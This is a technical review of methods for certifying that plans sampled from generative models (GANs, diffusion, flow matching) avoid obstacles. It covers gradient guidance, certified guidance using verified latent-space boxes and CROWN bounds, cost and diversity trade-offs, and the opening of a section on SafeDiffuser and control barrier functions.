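# Safety guarantees for plans sampled from deep generative models

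## Generative planners, guidance and what a safety guarantee can mean

A generative planner is a machine-learning model that turns random noise, and usually a start state or a view of the scene, into a whole candidate plan for a robot or vehicle. The plan is a sequence of future states (waypoints), actions, or both. Engineers train the model on recorded or simulated trajectories, and each new draw of noise yields another plan that resembles them. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) note in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that such planners accept rich inputs like images or language and can offer several distinct routes to the same goal, but that a sampled plan may lead to a collision or demand a motion the robot cannot make.

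Seven systems published between 2023 and 2026 add a certificate or a formal check to these planners. A certificate is a proof or sound computation showing that a precisely stated requirement, the specification, holds under stated assumptions. The seven systems intervene at different points, and each uses "safe" to mean something different. Comparing them requires understanding how sampling works, and then how gradient guidance, the uncertified method they compete with, works.

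### From noise to a plan

A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes a plan in one pass through a neural network:

$$\tau = G(z, y), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $z$ is the latent input, a random vector drawn from a standard Gaussian; $y$ is the condition, such as the robot's starting position; and $\tau$ is the plan. During training, a second network scores how closely generated plans resemble real ones, and training adjusts the generator $G$ to raise that score. After training, $G$ is a fixed function, so all the planner's randomness comes from $z$. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion models in the same way. We can then treat questions about random plans as questions about regions of latent inputs.

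Diffusion models reach a plan in many small steps. Training takes a recorded plan $\tau^0$, mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau^i = \bar\alpha_i \tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}\,\epsilon$ at noise level $i$, and fits a network $\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)$ to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. Sampling starts from pure noise $\tau^N$ and runs backwards through the levels. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the standard update:

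$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\left(\tau^i - \frac{1-\alpha_i^2}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right) + \sigma_i\,\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ sets how much one noising step shrinks the signal, $\bar\alpha_i$ is the product of these factors up to level $i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets how much fresh noise $\xi_i$ the denoising step adds. The bracket subtracts part of the predicted noise. The standard sampler typically needs 1,000 denoising steps, each requiring one network evaluation. The denoising diffusion implicit model is a deterministic variant that adds no noise during sampling, so the whole chain is a fixed map like $G$, with the initial $\tau^N$ as its latent input.

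Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to planning in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, which introduced a system named Diffuser. They objected to the usual method, in which a conventional optimiser searches for a good plan inside a learned model of the world, because strong optimisers exploit the model's errors and produce plans that look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Diffuser works without a separate optimiser. It treats the plan as a two-dimensional array, in which each column holds the state and action at one moment of execution, and denoises the entire array at once, so the last waypoint takes shape together with the first. A diffusion planner therefore has two time indices. The index $i$ counts denoising steps, during which the robot does not move, and the other index counts moments along the plan.

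Diffuser fixes the start and goal by overwriting their entries in the array after every denoising step, a technique borrowed from image inpainting, so the finished plan matches both exactly. Obstacles are harder to handle this way because avoiding a region is an inequality on every state in the plan, which gives no specific value to write in. For control, Diffuser can execute the first action, observe the new state and plan again. On Maze2D, a navigation benchmark, it instead followed a whole sampled plan and scored above 100, the score of a reference expert, in all three maze sizes.

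Flow matching swaps the noisy steps for a differential equation:

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt} = v_\theta(x(t), t, y), \qquad x(0) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \tau = x(1).$$

The network $v_\theta$ gives a velocity, which a numerical solver follows to turn the noise vector into a plan at $t = 1$. This $t$ is also the sampler's time, not the robot's. Training is again a regression. A common version pairs a noise vector $x_0$ with a recorded plan $x_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and fits $v_\theta$ at that point to the displacement $x_1 - x_0$. Lai and colleagues treat flow matching and diffusion as essentially equivalent when the noise is Gaussian.

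### Why clean data do not give clean plans

All of these training objectives reward resemblance to the data, and none includes a term for obstacles. Giacomarra and colleagues trained GANs on paths from a conventional planner. In a U-shaped maze, no training path hit a wall, yet only 8% of the GAN's plans stayed clear of the walls. In a field of obstacles, every training path avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, but only 11% of the generated plans did both. They attribute this to the model generalising over possible motions without explicit information about forbidden regions. Janner and colleagues had presented the same ability to generalise as an advantage. Their model, Diffuser, was trained only on straight trajectories and spliced pieces of them into V-shaped ones, but nothing in the mechanism prevents a splice that runs through a wall.

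There is also a topological reason for collisions when a scene offers two ways around an obstacle. If the generator is continuous, as the usual neural networks are, its path changes gradually as the latent input moves continuously from a value that gives a path left of a pillar to one that gives a path right of it. With the start and goal fixed on a flat floor, the path cannot get from one side to the other without crossing the pillar. Some latent inputs must therefore produce collisions, and they fill a region of positive, though perhaps tiny, probability. More clean data may shrink that region but cannot remove it while the planner keeps both routes.

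### Gradient guidance

Guidance steers a trained model towards desired outputs without retraining it. It needs a differentiable score $J(\tau)$, such as the distance to the nearest wall. At each denoising step Diffuser computes the usual mean $\mu$ and then draws

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\; \Sigma\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of that step's noise and $w$ sets the strength of the push. With a GAN one can climb the same kind of gradient in the latent space, in search of a $z$ whose plan scores well.

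In the GAN tests of Giacomarra and colleagues, guidance raised the share of acceptable plans from 8% to 100% in the maze and from 11% to 96% among the obstacles. At a road intersection, where the specification also required a left turn, the share rose from 27% to 72%. In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) tested harder cases, the scenarios in a driving benchmark where an existing diffusion planner always collided. With guidance from a hand-made distance score, the planner still collided in 74.29% of them.

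Guidance aims to sample from a reweighted distribution, $\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,e^{-w\,\ell(\tau)}$, where $\ell$ is a penalty for bad plans. Some unsafe plans remain because a finite penalty never reduces a plan's weight to zero. Suppose half of a planner's plans hit a wall, with a penalty of 3 each, and the other half have no penalty. With $w = 1$, the reweighted share of collisions is $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 4.7%; with $w = 2$, it is about 0.25%. These figures are only targets, and Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling does not, in general, draw from the reweighted distribution, even with exact gradients and an exact solver. Increasing $w$ also has limits. Giacomarra and colleagues warn that guidance can move samples far from anything in the data, and that when the requirement is infeasible, the output satisfies it only by coincidence.

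Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Shield* that a planner that averages many candidates can produce a plan that breaks the constraints, even when every candidate satisfies them. For example, the average of a plan that passes left of a pillar and one that passes right of it runs straight into the pillar.

Researchers who build these planners acknowledge the gap. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) observed at the outset that no method then guaranteed that a diffusion model's outputs would meet a specification. In July 2026, *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues) still described diffusion models' inability to enforce safety or dynamics constraints on their own as a key limitation in robotics.

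An alternative to guidance is to sample a plan, check it, and discard it if it fails. If the map is exact and the specification concerns only the waypoints, every plan that passes is correct. The unguided models of Giacomarra and colleagues took three seconds on average to produce 200 acceptable plans this way, while 200 guided searches took about 20 minutes. A certificate therefore has to offer something this method does not. It can remove the open-ended wait for an acceptable sample, or it can cover properties that cannot be verified by checking the waypoints.

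### Waypoints, path and execution

A check on the waypoints alone can pass a plan whose path runs through an obstacle. For example, if a round pillar of radius 1 is centred at the origin and a plan has successive waypoints (−1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), both waypoints lie outside the pillar, but the straight line between them runs through its centre.

Padding can close the gap. If consecutive waypoints are at most $d$ apart, and each is at least $\sqrt{r^2 + d^2/4}$ from the centre of a round obstacle of radius $r$, then by Pythagoras the straight segments between them also stay outside the obstacle. For the pillar, the bare waypoint check requires a distance of 1, while the padded check requires 1.56 at a spacing of 2.4 and 1.02 at a spacing of 0.4. The padded check also rejects some safe plans, which engineers call conservatism, and this gets worse as the spacing grows.

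The execution is the motion the robot makes under its real dynamics, and it can depart from the planned path even when that path is clear of obstacles. The path may require a tighter turn than the steering allows, or wind and wheel slip may push the robot off it. Ku and Lyu's first design question is which object to certify, and they choose the trajectory the car will drive when a controller follows the plan. They compute this trajectory from a simplified equation of car motion and predicted movements of the surrounding traffic, so a proof about it holds on the road only as far as the equation and predictions are accurate.

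Safety in a plan's waypoints, path or execution does not guarantee safety in the other two. Safe waypoints can lead to a crash, and an unsafe plan can end harmlessly if a controller brakes in time.

### How strong a claim can be

A proof can cover every case in a set. Nath and colleagues fix one plan and prove that the controlled robot stays in the safe region and reaches its goal from every start state in a given box, under every disturbance up to a given size. This guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only for those start states and disturbances, so it does not cover a gust slightly above the stated bound.

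Giacomarra and colleagues make a claim of probability one over the planner's own randomness. They replace the original distribution of latent inputs with a restricted one, $p_\varphi$, for which

$$\Pr_{z \sim p_\varphi}\big(G(z, y) \text{ satisfies } \varphi\big) = 1,$$

where $\varphi$ is the specification. In general, probability one tolerates exceptions whose total probability is zero. Of more practical weight is the fixed $y$. The certificate holds for one start position and would need fresh computation for a start a centimetre away, and disturbances during execution do not appear in it at all.

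A still weaker claim holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small error rate that the designer picks. Kim and colleagues use errors on held-out data to compute a margin around the predicted motion, and prove that the true motion stays within the margin with that probability. The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution. It covers the ends of blocks of actions but not the motion inside a block, so the waypoint problem also applies here. The probability is also an average over cases. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a type of scene that makes up one case in twenty could fail every time without contradicting the theorem. The claim also covers only a single plan. If it holds for each of twenty independent plans with probability exactly 95%, it holds for all twenty with probability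 about 36%.

Separately from their theorem, Kim and colleagues report empirical evidence of safety, with no constraint violations observed in 288 trials. If those trials were independent draws from the conditions of use, the true failure rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The trials could not show that the rate is zero, and the estimate would no longer be valid if the conditions changed. The same limits apply to the guided GAN's 100% result in the maze.

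### Five questions for every system

A 95% claim about the drive itself may be more useful to a passenger than a proof about waypoints, so the seven systems cannot be ranked by the strength of their guarantees alone. They can be compared by asking five questions about each.

1. What does the certificate cover: the waypoints, the path between them, or the execution?
2. How strong is the claim: every case in a set, probability one, probability at least $1 - \alpha$, or full compliance in tests?
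3. What does it assume? Typical assumptions are an exact map, a correct model of the robot's motion, a bound on disturbances, or new cases that resemble the old.
4. What does it cost in computing time, variety of plans and task success? Quality can suffer too. *HardFlow* (2025), a method for flow-matching models, enforces constraints only at the final step of sampling, because constraining every intermediate sample restricts the sampler needlessly and degrades the result.
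5. How large a model or system can it handle?

The designs differ so widely largely because of the fifth question. The direct approach would be neural network verification, which computes bounds that a network's output cannot exceed for any input in a region. According to Nath and colleagues, such tools scale to a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often contain millions. A designer who wants a proof must therefore shrink the planner, prove something about a smaller component that acts on its plans, or accept a statistical claim instead.

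## Certified guidance: restricting a generator to inputs verified to give safe plans

A generative planner's randomness enters through its latent input, so a designer can make every plan safe by controlling which latent inputs the network receives. Giacomarra and colleagues do this with a method they call certified guidance, which leaves the trained network unchanged. Before the robot starts planning, a verifier finds regions of latent inputs in which every point gives an acceptable plan. The planner then draws latent inputs only from those regions.

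Researchers had already verified generators for other purposes. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) took two latent points and computed the probability that an attribute of the output stays the same at a random point on the line between them. Certified guidance needs regions with volume, because a planner that draws Gaussian latent inputs would practically never land on a line.

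### Writing the requirement as a formula

Giacomarra and colleagues write the specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements over time. Its smallest formulas have the form $g(s(t)) > 0$, where $s(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $g$ might be the distance to a wall minus half a metre. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not", "and" and "until". The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ is true at time $t$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some moment between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment from $t$ up to that one. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, is shorthand for "true until $\varphi$". "Always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the time window.

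Under the yes/no semantics, $\chi_\varphi(\tau)$ is 1 if the plan $\tau$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$ and 0 if it violates it. The quantitative semantics gives the robustness $R_\varphi(\tau)$, a number that measures the margin of satisfaction or violation. For a basic comparison, the robustness is $g$ itself. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the lowest value in the window, and "eventually" takes the highest. For "until", the value at each candidate moment is the smaller of the robustness of $\varphi_2$ at that moment and the lowest robustness of $\varphi_1$ before it. The robustness of the whole formula is the highest of these values.

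If a plan's three waypoints exceed the required wall clearance by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 m, "always clear of the wall" has robustness 0.1. If the same waypoints score −3, −1 and 0.2 for being inside the goal region, "eventually in the goal" has robustness 0.2, and the two requirements together have robustness 0.1. A positive value means the plan satisfies the formula, a negative value means it does not, and a value of exactly zero is inconclusive.

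Certified guidance uses both semantics. Gradient search uses robustness, which increases as the second waypoint moves away from the wall. The certificate concerns the yes/no value.

One of the four test tasks asks a robot to cross a field of obstacles and reach a goal at (29, 29). Its formula is

$$\varphi = \Box\Big(\bigwedge_i s \text{ is outside obstacle } i\Big)\;\wedge\;\Diamond\Box\big(\lVert s-(29,29)\rVert_\infty \le 1\big).$$

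The second half reads "eventually always within 1 of the goal in both coordinates", so just passing through the goal would not count. If the time windows end with the plan, this half only requires the last waypoint to lie in the goal square.

### The satisfying set

Fix the start condition $y$. The maximal satisfying set contains every latent input whose plan meets the specification:

$$\bar B = \{z : \chi_\varphi(G(z,y)) = 1\}.$$

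Its probability under the original Gaussian $p$ is exactly the share of acceptable plans that the unmodified planner produces. The 8% acceptance rate of the GAN in the maze is therefore an estimate of the mass of $\bar B$ there. Computing $\bar B$ itself is generally infeasible, but any smaller set $B \subseteq \bar B$ will do for a guarantee. Giacomarra and colleagues cut the Gaussian off outside $B$ and rescale what remains:

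$$p_\varphi(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(B)} \;\text{ for } z \in B, \qquad p_\varphi(z) = 0 \;\text{ elsewhere.}$$

This meets both aims. A draw satisfies $\varphi$ with probability one because every point of $B$ does. Relative likelihoods also stay the same, $p_\varphi(z_1)/p_\varphi(z_2) = p(z_1)/p(z_2)$ for any two points in $B$, because the constant $p(B)$ cancels. This second aim is meant to keep the new planner close to the distribution that the old one learned from data.

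They build $B$ from separate boxes, each of which limits every coordinate of $z$ to an interval. Verifiers accept boxes as input, and a standard Gaussian restricted to a box splits into independent one-dimensional pieces that are easy to sample.

### A planner with one latent number

Suppose $z$ is a single standard normal variable, the planner passes a pillar at a sideways offset of $1.5z$ metres, and a plan is safe if the offset is at least 1 metre to either side. Then $\bar B$ contains every $z$ with $|z| \ge 0.667$, and about 50.5% of draws are safe.

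Suppose that a designer has certified two boxes, $[0.8, 2]$ and $[-2, -0.8]$. Together they hold about 37.8% of all draws, so they leave out a quarter of the safe probability. Most of the omitted probability lies in the thin strips between 0.667 and 0.8 on each side, and the rest lies beyond 2 on each side, where the plans are rare, wide detours.

To sample, the planner picks one of the boxes with equal probability and draws from a normal distribution truncated to that box. For the right-hand box, it can draw $u$ uniformly between 0.788 and 0.977, the normal distribution's cumulative probabilities at 0.8 and 2, and convert $u$ back into $z$. A draw of $u = 0.9$ gives $z = 1.28$ and an offset of 1.92 m. Within the boxes, values near $z = 1$ are 1.87 times as likely as values near $z = 1.5$, as in the original planner.

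### Bounding a network over a box

It is easy to see that $[0.8, 2]$ is safe when there is only one latent number, but for a deep network a verifier has to prove that $\chi_\varphi(G(z,y))$ equals 1 at all of the infinitely many points in a box.

Complete verification methods compute the exact minimum and maximum of a network's output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, report that one exact solver can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Incomplete methods run much faster because they compute only a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum, but this bound can be too low to prove anything.

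The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, replaces every quantity in the network by a range and pushes the ranges forward, layer by layer. The one-dimensional planner shows what goes wrong. A small network can compute the distance from the pillar as

$$|1.5z| = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 1.5z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Over the box $[0.8, 2]$, the first term ranges from 2.4 to 6 and the second from 1.2 to 3. Subtracting these ranges gives −0.6 to 4.8, but the true range of the difference is 1.2 to 3. The check fails because −0.6 is below the required 1 m, even though the whole box is safe. The subtraction combines the smallest $z$ in one term with the largest $z$ in the other, although each plan has only one value of $z$.

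CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, avoids this by carrying linear functions of the input in place of plain ranges. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the rules for a ReLU neuron whose input $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron passes $v$ through unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ it outputs zero. If zero lies strictly between them, two straight lines enclose the neuron's output:

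$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(v-l), \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

To find a lower bound, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. Where a neuron enters with a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line. It then multiplies through by the layer's weights and repeats the step for the layer before. At the end only the latent input remains, in a bound $F(z) \ge a^\top z + b$ that holds over the whole box. For a box with centre $z^*$ and radius $\varepsilon$ (half its width in each coordinate), the lowest value of that bound is

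$$a^\top z^* + b - \varepsilon\sum_j |a_j|.$$

In the example, ReLU$(z)$ equals $z$ throughout $[0.8, 2]$, so the expression becomes $3z - 1.5z = 1.5z$, with a minimum of 1.2. The terms partly cancel because both still use the same variable $z$. Around a centre of 1.4, interval bounds would certify a box of radius 0.24, which holds about 7% of draws. Linear bounds would certify a box of radius 0.73, which holds about 24%.

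A real planner repeats this kind of cancellation in every layer, so the errors of interval bounds compound. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended CROWN from simple layered networks to any computation built from operations with known linear bounds, and released the result as auto_LiRPA. Giacomarra and colleagues used this tool after encoding the generator and the STL formula as one computation, which takes a latent input and returns the yes/no value. Interval bounds on this computation were too conservative to be useful, so they switched to CROWN.

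Linear bounds are still loose when many neurons can have inputs on either side of zero. Newer verifiers tighten them by splitting a box into smaller ones and bounding each separately, and Li and colleagues describe processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Splitting helps most when the input has few coordinates, because halving each side of a 24-dimensional box just once produces 16.8 million pieces.

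The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. *TorchLean* (2026) offers a way to reduce that dependence. An outside verifier supplies bounds, and Lean, a proof-checking language, recomputes them and accepts only those it can justify.

### From one good point to a sampler

The algorithm uses ordinary gradient guidance to find candidates and leaves the proof to the verifier:

1. Draw a random latent input $z_0$ from the Gaussian.
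2. Follow the gradient of the robustness from $z_0$ to a latent input $z^*$ whose plan satisfies the specification with a good margin.
3. Put a box of radius 0.01 around $z^*$ and run the verifier on it.
4. If the box passes and does not overlap an earlier one, enlarge its radius by 0.005 and run the verifier again.
5. When a check fails, keep the largest box that passed and start again from a new $z_0$.

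Giacomarra and colleagues made up to 20 boxes for each GAN and up to five for each diffusion model. As printed, their pseudocode retests the failed box and never stores anything, but the intended procedure is clear from the accompanying text. They also tried growing each box faster in the directions that raise robustness most, but this worked less well. They suspect the gradient caused abrupt jumps in a latent space where small moves change the plan sharply.

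The new distribution is a mixture of truncated normals. Box $i$ restricts coordinate $j$ to $[l^i_j, u^i_j]$ and has the original probability

$$p(B_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\big(\Phi(u^i_j) - \Phi(l^i_j)\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of latent coordinates and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The sampler picks box $i$ with probability $p(B_i)/p(B)$ and then draws every coordinate independently from its truncated normal. The boxes do not overlap, so $p(B)$ is the sum of their probabilities.

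This sampler needs no check at run time. The result is also slightly stronger than the "probability one" of the formal statement, because the verifier's bound covers every point in a box and so excludes even exceptions with zero probability.

### How quickly boxes shrink

The product in $p(B_i)$ causes trouble as latent coordinates are added. To see how much, keep the pillar example but spread its randomness over $k$ independent standard normal coordinates:

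$$\text{offset} = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{k}}\,(z_1 + \dots + z_k).$$

The offset has the same distribution as before for every $k$, and 50.5% of plans are still safe. CROWN's bounds are exact because the function is linear. If a box is centred at the point where all coordinates are equal and the offset is 2.1 m ($z = 1.4$ in the original example), its largest safe radius is $1.1/(1.5\sqrt{k})$.

| Latent coordinates | Largest safe radius | Share of all draws inside the box |
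|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 24 | 0.15 | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The loss in this example comes entirely from the shape of the box, since the verifier makes no error. A box aligned with the coordinate axes touches a slanted safety boundary at one corner and leaves most of the safe region outside. Giacomarra and colleagues used GANs with about this many coordinates. They matched the size of the latent input to the length of the plan, which is 15 steps in the obstacle field, 24 in the maze and 30 in a drone task.

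The sampler draws directly inside the boxes, so it does not slow down when they hold only a tiny share of the Gaussian's probability. Giacomarra and colleagues wanted a closed formula because drawing from the full Gaussian until a sample lands in $B$ could take impractically long. They also compute the box probabilities as logarithms to keep the arithmetic stable.

Restricting the generator to a certified box reduces the variety of its plans. In the 24-coordinate example, offsets drawn from the box have a standard deviation of about 0.13 m, compared with 0.74 m among all safe plans on the same side. The box includes points with offsets from 1 m to 3.2 m, but reaching either extreme requires all 24 coordinates to be at the same end of their intervals. A certified planner with a few such boxes therefore produces a few groups of similar plans.

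### Results on four tasks

The four tasks were a U-shaped maze, a left turn at a road intersection, the obstacle field, and a drone flight over a city in which the drone had to avoid buildings. The training paths came from a probabilistic roadmap planner, a conventional method that connects random collision-free points into a network and searches it for a route. Giacomarra and colleagues define the acceptance rate as 200 divided by the number of draws needed to collect 200 acceptable plans.

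| Task | GAN, original | GAN, guided | GAN, certified | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, guided | Diffusion, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Intersection | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obstacle field | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Drone over city | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | not run | not run | not run |

The certified columns could have come out differently only if the software had a bug. The guided columns are more informative because they show where gradient search fails on its own. It failed on 28% of left turns with the GAN and 44% of obstacle crossings with the diffusion model, but succeeded every time in two of the seven cases.

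The diffusion results come from easier problems. Giacomarra and colleagues shortened the training paths for diffusion to 17 steps in the maze and 16 at the intersection. They also relaxed the STL constraints, because gradient search could not otherwise reach positive robustness. The two halves of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

### Cost against redrawing

Sampling is fast once the boxes exist. The certified GAN produced 200 acceptable plans in about half a second, compared with about 20 minutes for guidance. With diffusion models, the certified method took 2 seconds and guidance took 60 minutes.

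A fairer baseline is to sample from the original planner and discard the plans that fail, which gives the same guarantee about the waypoints. This took 3 seconds for 200 GAN plans and 15 seconds for 200 diffusion plans. Compared with this baseline, certification saves about 12.5 milliseconds per GAN plan.

Certified guidance saves computing time overall only once the time saved on each plan adds up to more than the time spent on verification. A single verifier run took about 2 minutes for a GAN, which is the time saved over 9,600 plans, but each box needs many runs. Growing a box from radius 0.01 to 0.145, roughly the limit in the 24-coordinate example, takes 29 runs, the last of which fails, or about an hour in total. Making up the time spent on twenty such boxes would take about 5.6 million plans from the same start. Giacomarra and colleagues suggest growing the boxes in parallel on separate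 computers and checking for overlaps at the end, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Certification still has an advantage where timing matters. With an acceptance rate of 8%, redrawing needs 12.5 attempts on average, and the first 50 attempts all fail about 1.5% of the time. The certified sampler always succeeds on the first draw. This could help a robot that repeatedly leaves from one known position and must have a plan within a fixed number of milliseconds.

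Giacomarra and colleagues could also use the boxes to distinguish regions of the generator's latent space that give left turns at the intersection from regions that give right turns. Discarding bad plans one at a time does not identify these regions.

### Which plans disappear

Restricting the generator to $B$ preserves relative likelihoods only between points inside $B$, so it can still remove some of the planner's usual behavior. If the search in the one-dimensional example had found only $[0.8, 2]$, the planner would never pass the pillar on the left, even though every likelihood ratio inside that box would be correct.

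The chance of losing a route this way depends on the number of searches. Suppose one route attracts a tenth of the gradient searches. Twenty independent searches all miss it with probability 12%, and five all miss it with probability 59%. The diffusion models had five searches, and Giacomarra and colleagues report that these kept ending up in the same regions, so the real chance of missing a route was probably higher than it would be for independent searches. At the intersection, the specification excludes right turns on purpose, but in the obstacle field several routes are acceptable and the formula doesn't require excluding any of them.

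Certification can also change how often the planner takes each remaining route. The original planner splits its safe plans evenly between left and right, but if the left-hand box were $[-1.2, -0.8]$ and the right-hand one $[0.8, 2]$, a third of the certified plans would go left.

This effect grows with dimension. Suppose 20 boxes in 24 dimensions have about the same Gaussian density, and one has a radius of 0.05 while the rest have a radius of 0.04. The larger box has $1.25^{24}$, or about 212, times the probability of each other box, so the sampler picks it 92% of the time. A small difference in where the verifier happened to stop would then determine which route the robot nearly always takes. A designer could give the boxes equal weights and keep the safety guarantee, but would give up the second aim.

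To check that certified plans remain typical, Giacomarra and colleagues added up the log-likelihoods of 200 latent inputs under the original Gaussian. They conclude that certified plans are as likely as guided ones or more so. Their numbers support this for the GANs in all four tasks. In the maze, for instance, the certified total was −7,063 and the guided total −8,956, so guidance had wandered into much less probable territory. For the diffusion models the numbers contradict it in all three tasks:

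| Diffusion task | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | −8,902 | −9,811 |
| Intersection | −8,459 | −8,692 |
| Obstacle field | −7,685 | −8,516 |

In the maze, the gap is 4.5 units of log-likelihood per plan, so the probability density of a typical certified latent input is about 90 times lower than that of a typical guided one.

This measure could not have detected a lost route. Dropping the left-hand box from the symmetric one-dimensional example leaves the average log-likelihood unchanged. A higher total is also not always better. In the GAN obstacle field, certified draws scored −3,740, above the −4,049 of the original planner's acceptable draws. Gaussian density peaks at the origin, but in many dimensions nearly all draws land well away from it, so the higher score indicates that the boxes lie unusually close to the centre. Comparing how often each planner takes each route would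 be a more direct test.

### Between the waypoints and away from the start

STL can describe motion in continuous time, but the verifier checks the formula only at the discrete states the planner outputs. In the maze, the specification keeps waypoints out of a rectangle with opposite corners at (20, 0) and (30, 30). Successive waypoints at (19.5, 28) and (21.5, 30.5) both comply, but the straight line between them crosses the rectangle's upper left corner. The rectangle includes a safety distance from the actual wall, which may or may not be large enough to keep that line from hitting the wall.

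*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos, 2007) describes a remedy for a related logic. If a sampled signal satisfies a formula with enough robustness, and the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions between samples, then the continuous signal satisfies the formula too. For straight segments and an "always stay clear" requirement, half the largest spacing between waypoints is a sufficient margin, because no point on a segment is further than that from its nearest waypoint. The two waypoints above are 3.2 apart and would need a margin of 1.6. A designer could enlarge the obstacles by this margin before verification and have the verifier bound the spacing as well, but the certified boxes would then be smaller.

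Each set of boxes also applies to only one start condition. Giacomarra and colleagues leave guarantees across the whole range of conditions to future work. A verifier can in principle treat the start position as another input with its own interval, but each box would then have to be safe for every start in that interval. The wider input and the looser bounds would shrink the boxes further.

The specification contains a map of the obstacles but no model of the robot, so the certificate does not cover execution.

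### The limits with diffusion models

With a diffusion model, the verifier has to carry its bounds backwards through every denoising step. Giacomarra and colleagues therefore used only six steps and sampled from the deterministic variant. Fresh noise at each step would have added another full set of random numbers for the boxes to cover. Removing this noise made verification feasible but, by their account, drastically reduced the variation among the plans.

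Diffusion models are also harder to verify because their latent input must have as many numbers as the plan itself, whereas a GAN's designer can choose the size. For the drone task, a diffusion model would need three numbers per waypoint, or 90 for a plan of 30 waypoints. A verifier run on the two-dimensional diffusion models took about 120 minutes, 60 times as long as for the GANs, and growing one box to radius 0.145 at that pace would take 58 hours. Giacomarra and colleagues report that the time grows exponentially with the model's complexity and latent dimension. They could not run the drone task with diffusion because it needed a larger latent input and more denoising steps.

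The practical limit on verification depends on more than the number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues computed certified bounds for image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Nath and colleagues say verification is practical only up to a few hundred. Linear methods can return a valid bound for a very large network, but Giacomarra and colleagues note that the bounds for larger models become too loose to use. A planner also needs the bound to hold over boxes wide enough to contain different plans, whereas a classifier's certificate can be useful even if it covers only very small changes to one image. Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying a small tracking controller instead of the generator.

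## SafeDiffuser: barrier constraints at every denoising step

Certified guidance has to bound the whole chain of denoising steps in advance, which limited Giacomarra and colleagues to six steps. *SafeDiffuser*, which Wei Xiao and colleagues at MIT posted in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025, avoids this analysis by correcting the network's output as the plan forms. At each denoising step, it solves a small optimisation problem that changes the plan just enough to satisfy a condition from control theory.

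### Control barrier functions

Engineers usually use control barrier functions to keep a moving machine out of danger. Suppose the machine has state $x$ and moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control. The designer describes safety with a function $b$ that is non-negative on safe states and negative elsewhere, such as the distance to a wall. This $b$ is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some allowed control satisfies

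$$\nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(b(x)) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so the smaller $b$ is, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If $\alpha(b) = b$ and $b$ is the distance to a wall in metres, a robot 10 m from the wall may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a robot 1 m away at up to 1 m/s. After $t$ seconds the distance is at least $b(0)e^{-t}$, so the robot never reaches the wall.

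A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. The standard theorem is that the safe set is forward invariant under any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output changes at a bounded rate as the state changes) that always satisfies the inequality. The inequality is linear in $u$, so a computer can quickly find the permitted control closest to the one the machine would otherwise use. This problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints.

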